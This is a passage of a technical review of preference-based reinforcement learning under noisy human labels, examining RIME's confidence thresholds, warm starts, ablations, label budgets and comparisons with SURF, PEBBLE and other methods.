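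A small network learns to predict these verdicts. For each action, it outputs an amount of evidence for "good" and an amount for "bad". If the total is e, the network's confidence is e / (e + 2), which is 0 with no evidence and 0.5 when e = 2. The program stores all feedback in a main buffer. It also keeps a second, "purified" buffer of feedback that matches the network's prediction, provided the confidence is above a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the feedback's accuracy. Training uses batches from both buffers, so confident matches count for more, but the other feedback still counts.

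In simulations, the purified buffer was 80% accurate when the feedback was 60% accurate, and 88% accurate when the feedback was 70% accurate. If the network and the feedback made errors independently, the network would need to be right only about 75% of the time to produce these figures. Labels on which two unreliable sources agree can thus be more accurate than either source. Removing the purified buffer reduced the performance of the policy learned from feedback by 23% when the feedback was 60% accurate and by 40% when it was 70% accurate.

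The same program requests feedback only when the network's confidence is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the setting. The cut-off for the purified buffer is 0.1 higher in each setting, so new feedback can't enter that buffer until further training has raised the network's confidence. RIME's sample-level version instead gives a label the most tolerance when it has just arrived.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applies a confidence cut-off to labels produced by the reward model. The agent's past behaviour provides an almost unlimited supply of unlabelled pairs. For each pair, the program treats the model's more probable answer as if it were an annotator's label, but trains on it only if the model gives it a probability above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. Park and colleagues tried cut-offs of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on Walker with 100 annotator labels, and only 0.95 did noticeably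 worse. Image classifiers commonly use 0.95, and Park and colleagues suggest that the best value is higher here because there are only two possible answers.

SURF's stricter cut-off of 0.999 is effectively the same as RIME's flip threshold. When RIME flips a label, it replaces the annotator's answer with the model's, so both methods require near-certainty before training on the model's own answer. RIME does this when the annotator disagrees with the model, whereas SURF does it for comparisons that no annotator has labelled.

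High confidence is a weaker safeguard when the model has learned from wrong labels. In SURF's original experiments, the simulated annotators made no mistakes. On Window Open, a robot-arm task, SURF needed 400 labels to match training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed 2,500. With noisy labels, SURF did much worse than PEBBLE. On Walker, Cheng and colleagues measured an average return of 211 for SURF and 692 for PEBBLE across five error rates. They didn't isolate the cause, and SURF's cropping of segments may have contributed, but model-made labels could easily multiply errors. SURF trains on batches with four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, and a confidently wrong model would mislabel many of those pairs in the same way.

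### Asking for feedback when the model is unsure

Uncertainty can also determine whether to request a label at all. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, study a simpler problem than reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm sees a situation, picks an action and gets an immediate reward. Before acting, it computes the entropy of its policy:

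H = − Σ π(a) ln π(a)

The entropy H is zero if the policy always picks the same action and ln k if it spreads its choices evenly over k actions. The algorithm consults a simulated expert only when H exceeds a threshold λ. The expert either names the action to take or penalizes the algorithm for choosing an action the expert would not recommend. Seraj and colleagues tuned λ on each dataset, and their method beat the baselines while consulting the expert on fewer than 30% of training steps.

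This threshold controls how much feedback the algorithm receives but doesn't check whether that feedback is correct. When the expert names an action, the algorithm always takes it, even if the expert is usually wrong. More accurate experts didn't always improve results. On Delicious, a dataset with many possible actions, one algorithm's regret (the reward it lost by not choosing the best actions) was 111 with an expert who was right 20% of the time and 137 with one who was right 80%. The proposed explanation is that bad advice makes the algorithm try more actions. This result may not carry over to reward models, but it is a reason not to judge a filter only by the accuracy of the labels it keeps.

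Entropy also differs from disagreement. Three networks that all predict 0.5 have the same average prediction, and therefore the same entropy, as three that predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. But s_P is zero in the first case and 0.33 in the second. Another label would be of little use if the networks all predict 0.5 because the two segments are equally good, but it could show which network is right if they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

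### When uncertainty should raise tolerance

When the model is unsure, it makes sense to accept an annotator's label but reject a model-made one. If the model gives an annotator's label a probability of 0.5, the model adds no information, but the label is itself evidence and, at an error rate of 0.3, is still correct with probability 0.7. A model-made label with a probability of 0.5 has only an even chance of being correct. By the same reasoning, disagreement should raise the flip threshold, which RIME keeps fixed, as well as the tolerance.

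The case for tolerance is weaker if annotators make most of their mistakes where the model is unsure. Li and colleagues simulate such errors by reversing the labels on the comparisons with the smallest predicted differences, where extra tolerance would accept the wrong labels. The case also weakens as the overall error rate rises, or if an annotator is known to be careless. With brain signals that are 60% accurate, a label is only slightly better than chance when the network predicts no preference either way. Giving that label a lower weight, as Wang and colleagues do, is then a sensible compromise between accepting and discarding it.

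Tolerance is also easier to justify if it is temporary, but RIME's way of rechecking labels makes it hard to test a doubtful label fairly. Once the filter has accepted the label, all three networks can train on it, and its KL divergence may later fall only because they have memorised it. Keeping each new label out of one network's training data would leave one prediction that the label hasn't influenced, but that network would have less data to train on.

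## How are the threshold's numbers chosen and changed during training?

RIME makes its extra tolerance temporary. The weight on the uncertainty term β_t·s_KL follows

β_t = max(β_min, β_max − kt)

β_t starts at β_max = 3 and falls by k at each step until it reaches β_min = 1, where it stays. Cheng and colleagues set k to 1/30 on the locomotion tasks and 1/300 on the robot-arm tasks. The filter's other settings (α = 0.5, β_max, β_min and the flip threshold of 6.91) are the same for all six tasks and every error rate.

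β_t decays over (β_max − β_min)/k steps, which is 60 for locomotion and 600 for the robot arm. These steps are presumably epochs (passes over the training comparisons). The pseudocode also uses t for the agent's own steps, but the agent on Walker takes 20,000 of those between query sessions, so a 60-step decay would end long before the second session. Training on Walker lasts about 150 to 200 epochs, so the decay takes up 30% to 40% of it. If the epochs are divided evenly among the ten query sessions, β_t reaches 1 by the fourth or fifth session.

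If ρ stays at 1 and s_KL at 0.5, the acceptance threshold falls from 2.0 to 1.0 during training, and the lowest probability at which RIME accepts a label rises from 0.14 to 0.37. In practice ρ and s_KL also change, so the threshold may not fall steadily.

Early leniency makes sense because a new reward model's predictions disagree with many correct labels, and there are few labels to spare. Later, the model can identify wrong labels more accurately, but it also has more opportunity to memorise them. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) tightens an image classifier's filter for the same reasons, but without start and end values set by hand. Each epoch, it computes a threshold for each class from the current scores and averages it with the old one. The old threshold might get a weight of 0.75 in the first epochs and 0.975 afterwards, so the threshold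 adapts quickly at first and then slowly. RIME doesn't average ρ with its old values, so one odd label can shift its threshold.

### Sweeps on one task

Cheng and colleagues tested values for each setting on Walker with 1,000 labels, an error rate of 0.3 and five runs per value.

| Setting | Values tried | Best on Walker |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| β_max | 1, 3, 5, 10 | 3 |
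| k | 0.01, 1/30, 0.06, 0.1 | 1/30 |
| Flip threshold | 4.61, 6.91, 9.21 | 9.21 |

The best α is the value from the theorem, but changing α has little effect on the threshold. At ρ = 1, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.1, whereas raising β_max from 3 to 5 adds 1.0 at the start of training if s_KL is 0.5. This helps explain why RIME is sensitive to the weight of the uncertainty term. Cheng and colleagues attribute that sensitivity to the small number of labels and epochs.

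The sweep of β_max mixes two effects, because a higher starting value also takes longer to decay. At k = 1/30, the decay takes 120 epochs from β_max = 5 and 270 from β_max = 10. Training ends before 270 epochs, so with β_max = 10, β_t never falls below about 3.3. The filter is therefore too lenient both early and late in training, and we can't tell from the sweep which of these hurts performance.

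Cheng and colleagues therefore advise anyone who raises β_max to raise k too, so that β_t reaches its minimum within a third to a half of all epochs. For T epochs in total, that means

k = (β_max − β_min) / (fT), with f between 1/3 and 1/2

With 180 epochs and β_max = 5, k should be between 0.044 and 0.067. This advice is sensible, but the sweeps don't test it directly because they vary each setting separately.

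A flip threshold of 9.21 worked best on Walker. At that setting, a label is reversed only if the model assigns it a probability below 0.0001. Cheng and colleagues kept 6.91 because it gave more balanced results across the locomotion tasks.

A threshold tuned at one error rate may not suit another. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) varies a confidence cut-off for model-made labels when training language models on noisy comparisons. On a dialogue dataset, a cut-off of 0.70 gave a higher win rate than 0.60 at 20% noise (68% against 65%), but a lower one at 30% noise (65% against 74%). On a summarisation dataset, 0.60 was best at all three noise rates, though at 30% noise the choice made almost no difference. The results are erratic, so some of the variation may be chance, but they give little support for a universal value.

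### Fixed against moving thresholds

Cheng and colleagues also compared RIME's moving acceptance threshold with five fixed ones, again at an error rate of 0.3:

| Acceptance threshold | Lowest accepted probability | Walker return | Button Press success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 98 | 36.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 179 | 64.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 256 | 58.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 468 | 49.0% |
| 1.3 | 0.27 | 325 | 56.6% |
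| Moving (RIME) | Varies | 741 | 80.0% |

On Walker, RIME's moving threshold settled at 0.972. Fixed thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1 scored far lower than the moving one, so finding the right final value isn't enough. If s_KL is about 0.5, RIME's threshold is at least 1.5 at the second session, which is more lenient than any of the fixed thresholds. By the end of training, it is stricter than the best-scoring fixed threshold.

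With five runs per threshold, the gap between 741 and 468 is about 2.6 standard errors. On Button Press, the gap between 80.0% and 64.8% is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

On Walker, every fixed threshold did worse than having no acceptance threshold. Removing the threshold while keeping the rest of RIME gave a return of 492. On Button Press, the same change gave 35.1% success, lower than with any of the five fixed thresholds. The number of labels probably explains much of this difference. Button Press had 20,000 labels and Walker only 1,000, so a filter that discarded too many correct labels would do more harm on Walker.

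The comparison doesn't show why the moving threshold works. The threshold moves both because β_t decays and because ρ and s_KL change with the data. A useful test would be to lower the threshold from 2 to 1 on a fixed schedule. If that did as well as RIME, one could drop the theorem and the uncertainty term.

### How an early mistake feeds the next round

With the fixed threshold of 0.5, filtering can go wrong from the start. If the model predicts the same total reward for two segments, either label has a probability of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.69, which is above the threshold. The filter therefore rejects the label whichever segment the annotator picks, and the model can't learn from that comparison. The filter accepts a label only if the model's total predicted reward for the preferred segment is already at least 0.43 higher than for the other.

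Training on the accepted labels then reinforces the model's existing ranking, whether or not it is correct. If the ranking is wrong, rechecking old labels doesn't help much, because the model used to recheck them now makes the same mistake with higher confidence. The agent also stops producing behaviour that the model wrongly scores low, so later sessions contain fewer comparisons that could correct the error.

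*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) describes such vicious cycles in text classification and attributes them to selecting labels with the model that is still being trained on them. The problem is worst at high error rates. Its remedy is to separate label selection from training, so that the classifier doesn't choose its own training data. In RIME, the same three networks assess the labels and are trained on them, so their starting point matters.

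### Why the filter needs a warm start

A filter can improve the labels only if the model ranks segments better than chance. Take a simple filter that keeps a label if it agrees with the model's ranking, and suppose the model and the annotators make independent mistakes. At an error rate of 0.3, the results are:

| Comparisons the model ranks correctly | Labels kept | Kept labels that are correct |
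|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 54% | 78% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 62% | 90% |

A model that guesses at random discards half the labels without changing the error rate among the rest, and one that does worse than chance raises that rate.

RIME's warm start trains the reward model on the novelty reward during pre-training and is meant to supply a useful ranking. The model's output must lie between −1 and 1, so the program subtracts the average novelty reward, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result. The networks then minimise the squared error of their predictions.

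Novelty is a reasonable first guide for learning to walk, though it would be a bad one for a task such as standing still, because a robot that moves around reaches more new states than one lying on the floor.

Besides helping with filtering, the warm start helps preserve what the policy learned in pre-training. PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the critic, which then has to learn from a reward model trained on a few noisy labels. The critic's poor estimates can undo the policy's pre-training. RIME keeps the policy, the critic and the reward model, all of which already fit the novelty reward. On Walker and Quadruped with 30% wrong labels, Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced the drop in performance after pre-training and sped up the recovery.

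However, the scaling could make the warm-started model far too confident. If one segment is a standard deviation more novel than another at every step, the model rates it a third of a point higher per step, or 16.7 points higher over 50 steps. A gap of 6.9 points is enough to flip a label, and an average novelty difference of 0.41 standard deviations produces that gap. In the published pseudocode, the first flips come before the reward model has trained on any labels, so RIME could reverse a correct answer because the annotator preferred the less novel segment. Waiting a session or two before flipping any labels would be an easy precaution.

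Other methods start with knowledge of the task. *TREND* uses a few expert demonstrations in pre-training and again during online learning, which gives the policy a strong start and guarantees some error-free training data. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds prior knowledge into the reward model. For tasks with camera images, that knowledge comes from a reward model trained on 100 demonstrations. Demonstrations should be a better guide than novelty, but they require someone who can perform the task.

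### Which part matters when

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of RIME and measured the effect over five runs. The Walker columns give returns, and the Button Press columns give success rates.

| Parts in use | Walker, ε = 0.1 | Walker, ε = 0.3 | Button Press, ε = 0.1 | Button Press, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
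| Both thresholds | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Warm start and flip threshold | 886 | 492 | 89.8% | 35.1% |
| Warm start and acceptance threshold | 842 | 693 | 96.9% | 51.4% |
| All three | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

On Walker at ε = 0.3, the thresholds alone raise the return only slightly, from 431 to 457, and a warm start alone raises it to 483. Together they raise it to 741, far more than the sum of the two gains. This would be expected if the filter needs a usable model before it can assess labels.

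On Button Press, by contrast, using both thresholds without a warm start raises success from 22.0% to 64.7%. Training there uses 20,000 labels over 200 query sessions, which apparently gives the model time to become accurate enough to be used for judging labels without a warm start. Walker has only ten sessions, so a bad start affects a much larger part of training.

The acceptance threshold matters most at the higher error rate. Removing it from the full method at ε = 0.3 lowers performance by 249 points on Walker and 45 percentage points on Button Press. At ε = 0.1, the drop on Walker is only 23 points, well within the variation between runs.

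The evidence for flipping is weaker. Adding the flip threshold to the warm start alone lowered success on Button Press at ε = 0.1 from 92.7% to 89.8%, although Cheng and colleagues write that it always brought some improvement. Adding it to the warm start and acceptance threshold together improved all four results, but the largest gain, from 51.4% to 80.0%, is about 1.6 standard errors.

### Tuning without the true reward

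Cheng and colleagues could compare settings because the simulator gave them the true return. Someone collecting human comparisons usually has no such score, and Cheng and colleagues list the extra tuning effort among RIME's limitations. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out a similar problem in research on noisy labels, where most studies report either the best test accuracy or the average over the last few epochs, neither of which a practitioner could use to choose a model.

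Tuning by trial and error also takes many labels. The sweeps on Walker cover 12 combinations of settings, each with five runs of 1,000 labels. Every run produces its own behaviour and needs its own comparisons, so the sweeps take 60,000 labels to tune a method meant to work with 1,000.

Copying the published values can give poor results. When Li and colleagues reran RIME on Walker with its published settings, 1,000 labels and random errors at ε = 0.3, they measured a return of 363, about half of the original 741. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause is unknown. Defaults also did badly in *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test covering 13 methods for learning from crowdworkers' labels and 35 datasets.

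Herde and colleagues found that it works better to hold back some of the noisy labels and choose the settings that gave the best predictions of them. This came fairly close to tuning on true labels. The most robust version ranked each setting under several noisy measures and picked the one with the best average rank.

It may seem strange that wrong labels can identify the better model, but the arithmetic is simple if errors are random. A reward model that ranks a share a of comparisons correctly agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

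a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = ε + a(1 − 2ε)

Accuracy on noisy held-out labels rises with true accuracy a as long as the label-flip rate ε is below one half. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives a theoretical justification for choosing models by this noisy accuracy, and *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2024) reports near-optimal results from using it to decide when to stop training.

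A held-out set with noisy labels must be larger than one with checked labels. At ε = 0.3, two models that are 90% and 80% accurate agree with the noisy labels 66% and 62% of the time, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four. Detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, or about six times as many here. If only the better model is right on 12% of comparisons and only the worse one is right on 2%, separating them by two standard errors takes about 50 checked labels or about 350 noisy ones, which is a third of Walker's label budget.

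Checked labels are also safer when the error rate is unknown. If more than 50% of the labels are wrong, as in the human datasets in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, random errors would make the worse model score higher. Systematic errors can make the scores misleading at lower error rates.

Even when held-out labels are error-free, a reward model that predicts them better doesn't always train a better agent. In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) tuned standard preference learning on three simulated robots with error-free labels, choosing settings either by the agent's true return or by the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. On Hopper, choosing by accuracy rather than by return raised accuracy from 92.1% to 93.2% but cut the return from 1,325 to 745. On the other two robots, the return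 fell by only 4% and 6%. This is probably because accuracy counts all comparisons equally, while an agent can repeatedly exploit one behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

Some evidence suggests that a modest set of expert judgements is still useful. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had an expert compare 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander. Their coefficient measures how well a reward function matches the expert's judgements. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. Eleven practitioners then tuned the reward function by hand. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With so few practitioners, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

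The set can also be too small. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the same coefficient for a racing game and finds that it predicts success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The full dataset had 400 preferences, but the main experiments collected at most 40, probably too few for the coefficient to help much.

For a trust threshold, the most useful checked set would keep the annotator's original answer beside the corrected one, because it would show how many correct labels a threshold discards and how many wrong ones it accepts. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) briefly explores tuning on a small subset of this kind. With 100 rechecked comparisons at ε = 0.3, about 70 would be correct and 30 wrong. If the filter mishandles 20% of each group, the standard errors of those two rates are about 5 and 7 percentage points. That is precise enough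 to rule out a bad threshold, but not to choose between 0.9 and 1.0.

A user could try many thresholds on the comparisons stored from a single run, training a reward model with each and scoring it on the checked set. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't measure how the threshold affects the agent's later behaviour. The user would therefore be wise to train agents with the best two or three settings and have someone compare the results.

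## What does filtering gain in performance, and how many labels does it cost?

In principle, a reward model can cope with random errors without a filter. Suppose that a careful annotator would prefer segment A with probability p, and that slips reverse a share ε of the answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the probability that the recorded label favours A as

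ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The arithmetic is the same as for a model's agreement with noisy held-out labels. As long as ε is below 0.5, the result rises with p and is above one half whenever p is. At ε = 0.3, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54. The labels still favour the better segment, but less clearly, and the errors average out with enough labels.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that a reward model trained on unlimited data with cross-entropy, or any of a broad class of other losses, ranks all options correctly. The proof assumes that most answers favour the better option, so it still applies after random flips. It also assumes data on every possible pair, and it covers only single choices, such as picking one reply to a prompt. A robot's rewards add up over many steps, so their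 sizes matter as well as their order, and random errors shrink them. At ε = 0.3, neither answer can get more than 70% of the labels, so the gap between two segments' total rewards should be at most ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. RIME flips a label only at a gap of 6.9, so it would never flip one if its reward model matched the true frequencies of the noisy labels.

### What a noisy label is worth

Random errors greatly reduce accuracy when data is limited. Nishimori and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that usually favoured the higher digit. With a cross-entropy loss, the network identified the higher digit in new pairs 90% of the time without added errors, 74% at ε = 0.2 and 58% at ε = 0.4. Training ran for 100 passes, which is probably long enough for the network to memorise wrong labels. Some other losses gave much higher accuracy on the same data, so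 a shortage of labels doesn't explain the whole drop.

Unfiltered training can work when there are far more labels and the model sees each one only once. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained language reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them mislabeled. The models kept getting better at picking good replies as the number of comparisons grew, although each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. The wrong labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula, so they fell mostly on pairs of replies close in quality, where a wrong label does less harm.

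Chowdhury and colleagues also calculate that when a fraction ε of labels is randomly wrong, training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to guarantee the same performance as it would without errors. The result assumes a simple class of policies, a fixed dataset and a loss corrected for a known error rate, so it is only a rough guide for RIME.

| Error rate | Noisy labels needed to replace one correct label | Correct labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth |
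|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 640 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 10 |

A filter can raise these values by removing errors, but it also throws away correct labels. For the simple filter that keeps only the labels the reward model agrees with, the trade-off on 1,000 labels at ε = 0.3 is:

| Comparisons the model ranks correctly | Labels kept | Correct labels they are worth |
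|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 160 |
| 50% | 500 | 80 |
| 60% | 540 | 167 |
| 70% | 580 | 276 |
| 80% | 620 | 403 |
| 100% | 700 | 700 |

By this measure, filtering helps only if the model already ranks about 60% of comparisons correctly. Below that, the harm from losing labels outweighs the benefit of removing errors. These figures overstate the benefit of filtering, because the errors that get through agree with the model's mistakes and don't average out as random errors do.

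### RIME against four other methods

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks at five error rates from 0.1 to 0.3, with ten runs each. They compared it with PEBBLE and with three methods that extend PEBBLE to get by with fewer labels:

- SURF adds labels made by the reward model.
- RUNE, from *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on whose reward the ensemble disagrees.
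- MRN, from *Meta-Reward-Net*, adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting Q-function performs on the preference data.

The table averages results over all five error rates, using returns for the first three tasks and success rates for the others. It also gives standard deviations for PEBBLE and RIME.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 ± 133 |
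| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 ± 96 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 ± 181 |
| Button Press | 50% ± 30 | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% ± 23 |
| Sweep Into | 19% ± 30 | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% ± 43 |
| Hammer | 26% ± 32 | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% ± 42 |

RIME beats PEBBLE on five of the six tasks. If each average covers 50 runs, the gaps range from about two standard errors on Hammer to about seven on Quadruped. The two methods tie on Cheetah, probably because PEBBLE already performs well there despite label errors, so filtering them out helps little. The comparison tests all of RIME, including its warm start, so filtering may not account for all of the gains.

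The experiments behind these averages used twice as many labels at error rates of 0.2 and above as at lower rates, and on Hammer they used four times as many at 0.3. Hammer's budgets of 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 labels roughly follow the yardstick, by which a label is worth a quarter as much at an error rate of 0.3 as at 0.1. The results therefore show how RIME performs with extra labels to offset the errors.

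RIME doesn't seem to do worse than PEBBLE when all the labels are correct. With the Oracle annotator, it scored 959 on Walker against PEBBLE's 877, and 678 on Quadruped against 620. Both methods always succeeded on Button Press. On Hammer, RIME succeeded 56% of the time and PEBBLE 37%, though with five runs that gap could be due to chance.

With noisy labels, all three label-saving methods averaged below PEBBLE on every task. With correct labels, they can outperform it. On Hammer, MRN succeeded 67% of the time with Oracle labels, compared with 37% for PEBBLE, but with random errors MRN averaged 6% and PEBBLE 26%.

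Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to save labels rely too heavily on label quality. This makes sense, because when a method makes more use of each label, a wrong label does more damage. SURF can copy a mistake to many unlabelled pairs. MRN uses the same noisy labels to train the reward model and to evaluate the Q-function. With RUNE, contradictory labels may keep the ensemble in disagreement, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for behaviour that is no longer new. The experiments don't test these explanations separately. Filtering's advantage over unfiltered methods depends on the errors being random, and unfiltered methods did better in some later tests with other kinds of error.

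### Doubling the labels

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels at a fixed error rate, with five runs per setting. The smaller label count was 500 on Walker, 2,000 on Quadruped and 10,000 on Button Press.

| Task and error rate | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, labels doubled | RIME | RIME, labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 0.2 | 490 | 656 | 806 | 894 |
| Walker, 0.3 | 230 | 431 | 493 | 741 |
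| Quadruped, 0.2 | 171 | 212 | 400 | 477 |
| Quadruped, 0.3 | 125 | 165 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press, 0.2 | 21.6% | 26.2% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Button Press, 0.3 | 17.8% | 22.0% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

At ε = 0.2, RIME with the smaller label budget did better than PEBBLE with twice as many labels. The gap is large on Button Press and Quadruped, so RIME more than halved the number of labels needed on those tasks. At ε = 0.3, RIME did slightly better in the same comparison on Walker and Button Press, but neither gap is much more than one standard error. On Quadruped, PEBBLE did better by about 2.5 standard errors.

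Extra labels help RIME more at the higher error rate. On Button Press at ε = 0.2, it already succeeds 92% of the time, so it has little room to improve. At ε = 0.3, doubling the labels doubles its success rate, while PEBBLE barely improves. One likely reason is that extra labels make RIME's reward model more accurate, which also makes its filter more accurate.

With too few labels, RIME can do worse than PEBBLE. On Hammer at ε = 0.3, RIME succeeded 1.8% of the time with 20,000 labels, while PEBBLE succeeded 15.7% of the time. With the 80,000 labels used in the main experiments, RIME reached 58.5% and PEBBLE 8.6%. The result at 20,000 labels is consistent with a reward model that never became accurate enough for filtering to help. A user with a hard task and few labels might therefore do better with no filter or a much more lenient one.

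### Where more labels stop helping

Cheng and colleagues then raised the error rate until RIME failed. We can combine those runs with the earlier ones on Walker to compare the returns with the yardstick of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Error rate | Labels | Correct labels they are worth | RIME's return on Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 320 | 909 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 180 | 806 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 360 | 894 |
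| 0.3 | 500 | 80 | 493 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 160 | 741 |
| 0.35 | 1,000 | 90 | 647 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 40 | 498 |
| 0.4 | 5,000 | 200 | 501 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 400 | 555 |
| 0.45 | 1,000 | 10 | 164 |
| 0.45 | 10,000 | 100 | 313 |

Up to an error rate of 0.35, RIME's return closely follows the number of correct labels that the noisy set is equivalent to. The return is about 500 to 650 for sets equivalent to 80 or 90 correct labels, about 750 to 800 for 160 or 180, and about 900 for more than 300.

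The pattern doesn't hold at an error rate of 0.4. Ten thousand labels should carry as much information as 400 correct ones, more than in any other row, but the return is only 555, so a lack of information in the labels can't fully explain the low return. The reward model may memorise errors during its many passes through the data, or the filter may fail because its settings came from tests at 0.3. Running PEBBLE with the same labels would help distinguish these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues report only RIME's results for this setting.

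They consider RIME to have failed on Walker at an error rate of 0.45. At 0.5, where the labels contain no information about the task, RIME still scored 145 with 5,000 labels and 217 with 10,000, so its returns of 164 to 313 at 0.45 mean that it learned very little from the labels. On Cheetah, they consider it to have failed at 0.4, where the return was 247 with 1,000 labels and 393 with 10,000.

Other methods can still succeed at this error rate if they have another source of information. *TREND* reached over 80% success on three robot-arm tasks with 40% wrong labels, using one to three expert demonstrations per task. RIME still performed worse than *TREND* when it was given demonstrations too.

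### Five students and a backflip

RIME's test with real annotators seems to contradict this limit. Nearly 40% of the five students' labels disagreed with the experts' reward function, yet an agent trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 labels, collected ten at a time.

RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE in this small but carefully designed test. For each student, Cheng and colleagues ran both methods side by side, then pooled and shuffled the clips so the student couldn't tell which method a pair came from. They didn't mix labels from different students. Labelling took each student about five minutes, or 20 minutes including waiting.

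The test is still very small. With five students, even a win for RIME with every one of them would happen by chance once in 32 times if the methods were equally good. The test covers one task and doesn't separate the filter's effect from the warm start's. The filter also had little data, since the first session supplied only ten labels for setting ρ.

If the students had erred at random, their 100 labels would have been about as useful as four correct ones. Four comparisons seem far too few to teach a robot backflips, so the errors were probably not random. There are several ways 40 wrong labels could do less harm than this estimate implies.

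Most of the errors may have fallen on close pairs. Early in training, many pairs show two equally poor attempts, so it hardly matters which one the student picks. Suppose the students guessed on 80 such pairs out of the 100 and labelled the other 20 correctly. The error rate would be about 40%, but the labels would still include 20 correct ones for pairs that clearly differed.

The students may also have applied a sensible standard of their own, such as preferring a clean landing where the reward function favours a faster spin. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that human answers disagreed with labels computed from a task's reward, and it warns that tests with computed labels can be misleading. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with computed labels than with human ones, although the computed labels were error-free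 by definition. A label that contradicts the reward function can evidently still be useful for training.

Finally, the task may suit RIME's warm start. A tumbling robot passes through unusual positions, so a reward for novelty could favour something like a flip before the first label arrives. Rerunning the test with the warm start but without the two thresholds would show how much the filter contributed.

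### How much the runs vary

RIME can have a higher average and still be unreliable. On Hammer at ε = 0.3, its average success rate is 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. If every run had ended at either 0 or 100%, the standard deviation would be about 49 points, so most runs must have ended near 0 or 100%.

More labels can increase this spread. On Quadruped at ε = 0.3, doubling them raised RIME's average return from 117 to 301 and its standard deviation from 24 to 184, presumably because some runs began to succeed while others still failed. With the larger budget, PEBBLE averaged 165 with a standard deviation of only 35, so it was consistently poor. A small spread is therefore good only when the average is high. RIME achieved both on Button Press at ε = 0.1, with a success rate of 99.9% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

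Another way to express the spread is the chance that a single RIME run beats a single PEBBLE run. If returns are roughly normally distributed, this chance at ε = 0.3 with the larger budgets is about 93% on Walker and 77% on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues summarise their B-Pref results by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between methods steadier, but it can hide the failures that matter to someone who can do only one run. On Hammer, such a failure would be easy to notice because the screw would not be in the wall, but another attempt would take 80,000 new labels.

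## What are the alternatives to a single cut-off?

RIME's acceptance threshold is reliable only if ρ, its estimate of how badly the model fits correct labels, is accurate. Other methods don't use ρ, but most still have a setting that serves the same purpose as the threshold, and that setting is often effectively a guess at the error rate.

### Keeping a fixed share of the labels

Adaptive denoising training (ADT), which comes from research on recommender systems, ranks labels by loss and drops a set share of them, starting with the highest losses. Cheng and colleagues added it to PEBBLE with a share that grows during training:

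share dropped = min(ct, 0.3)

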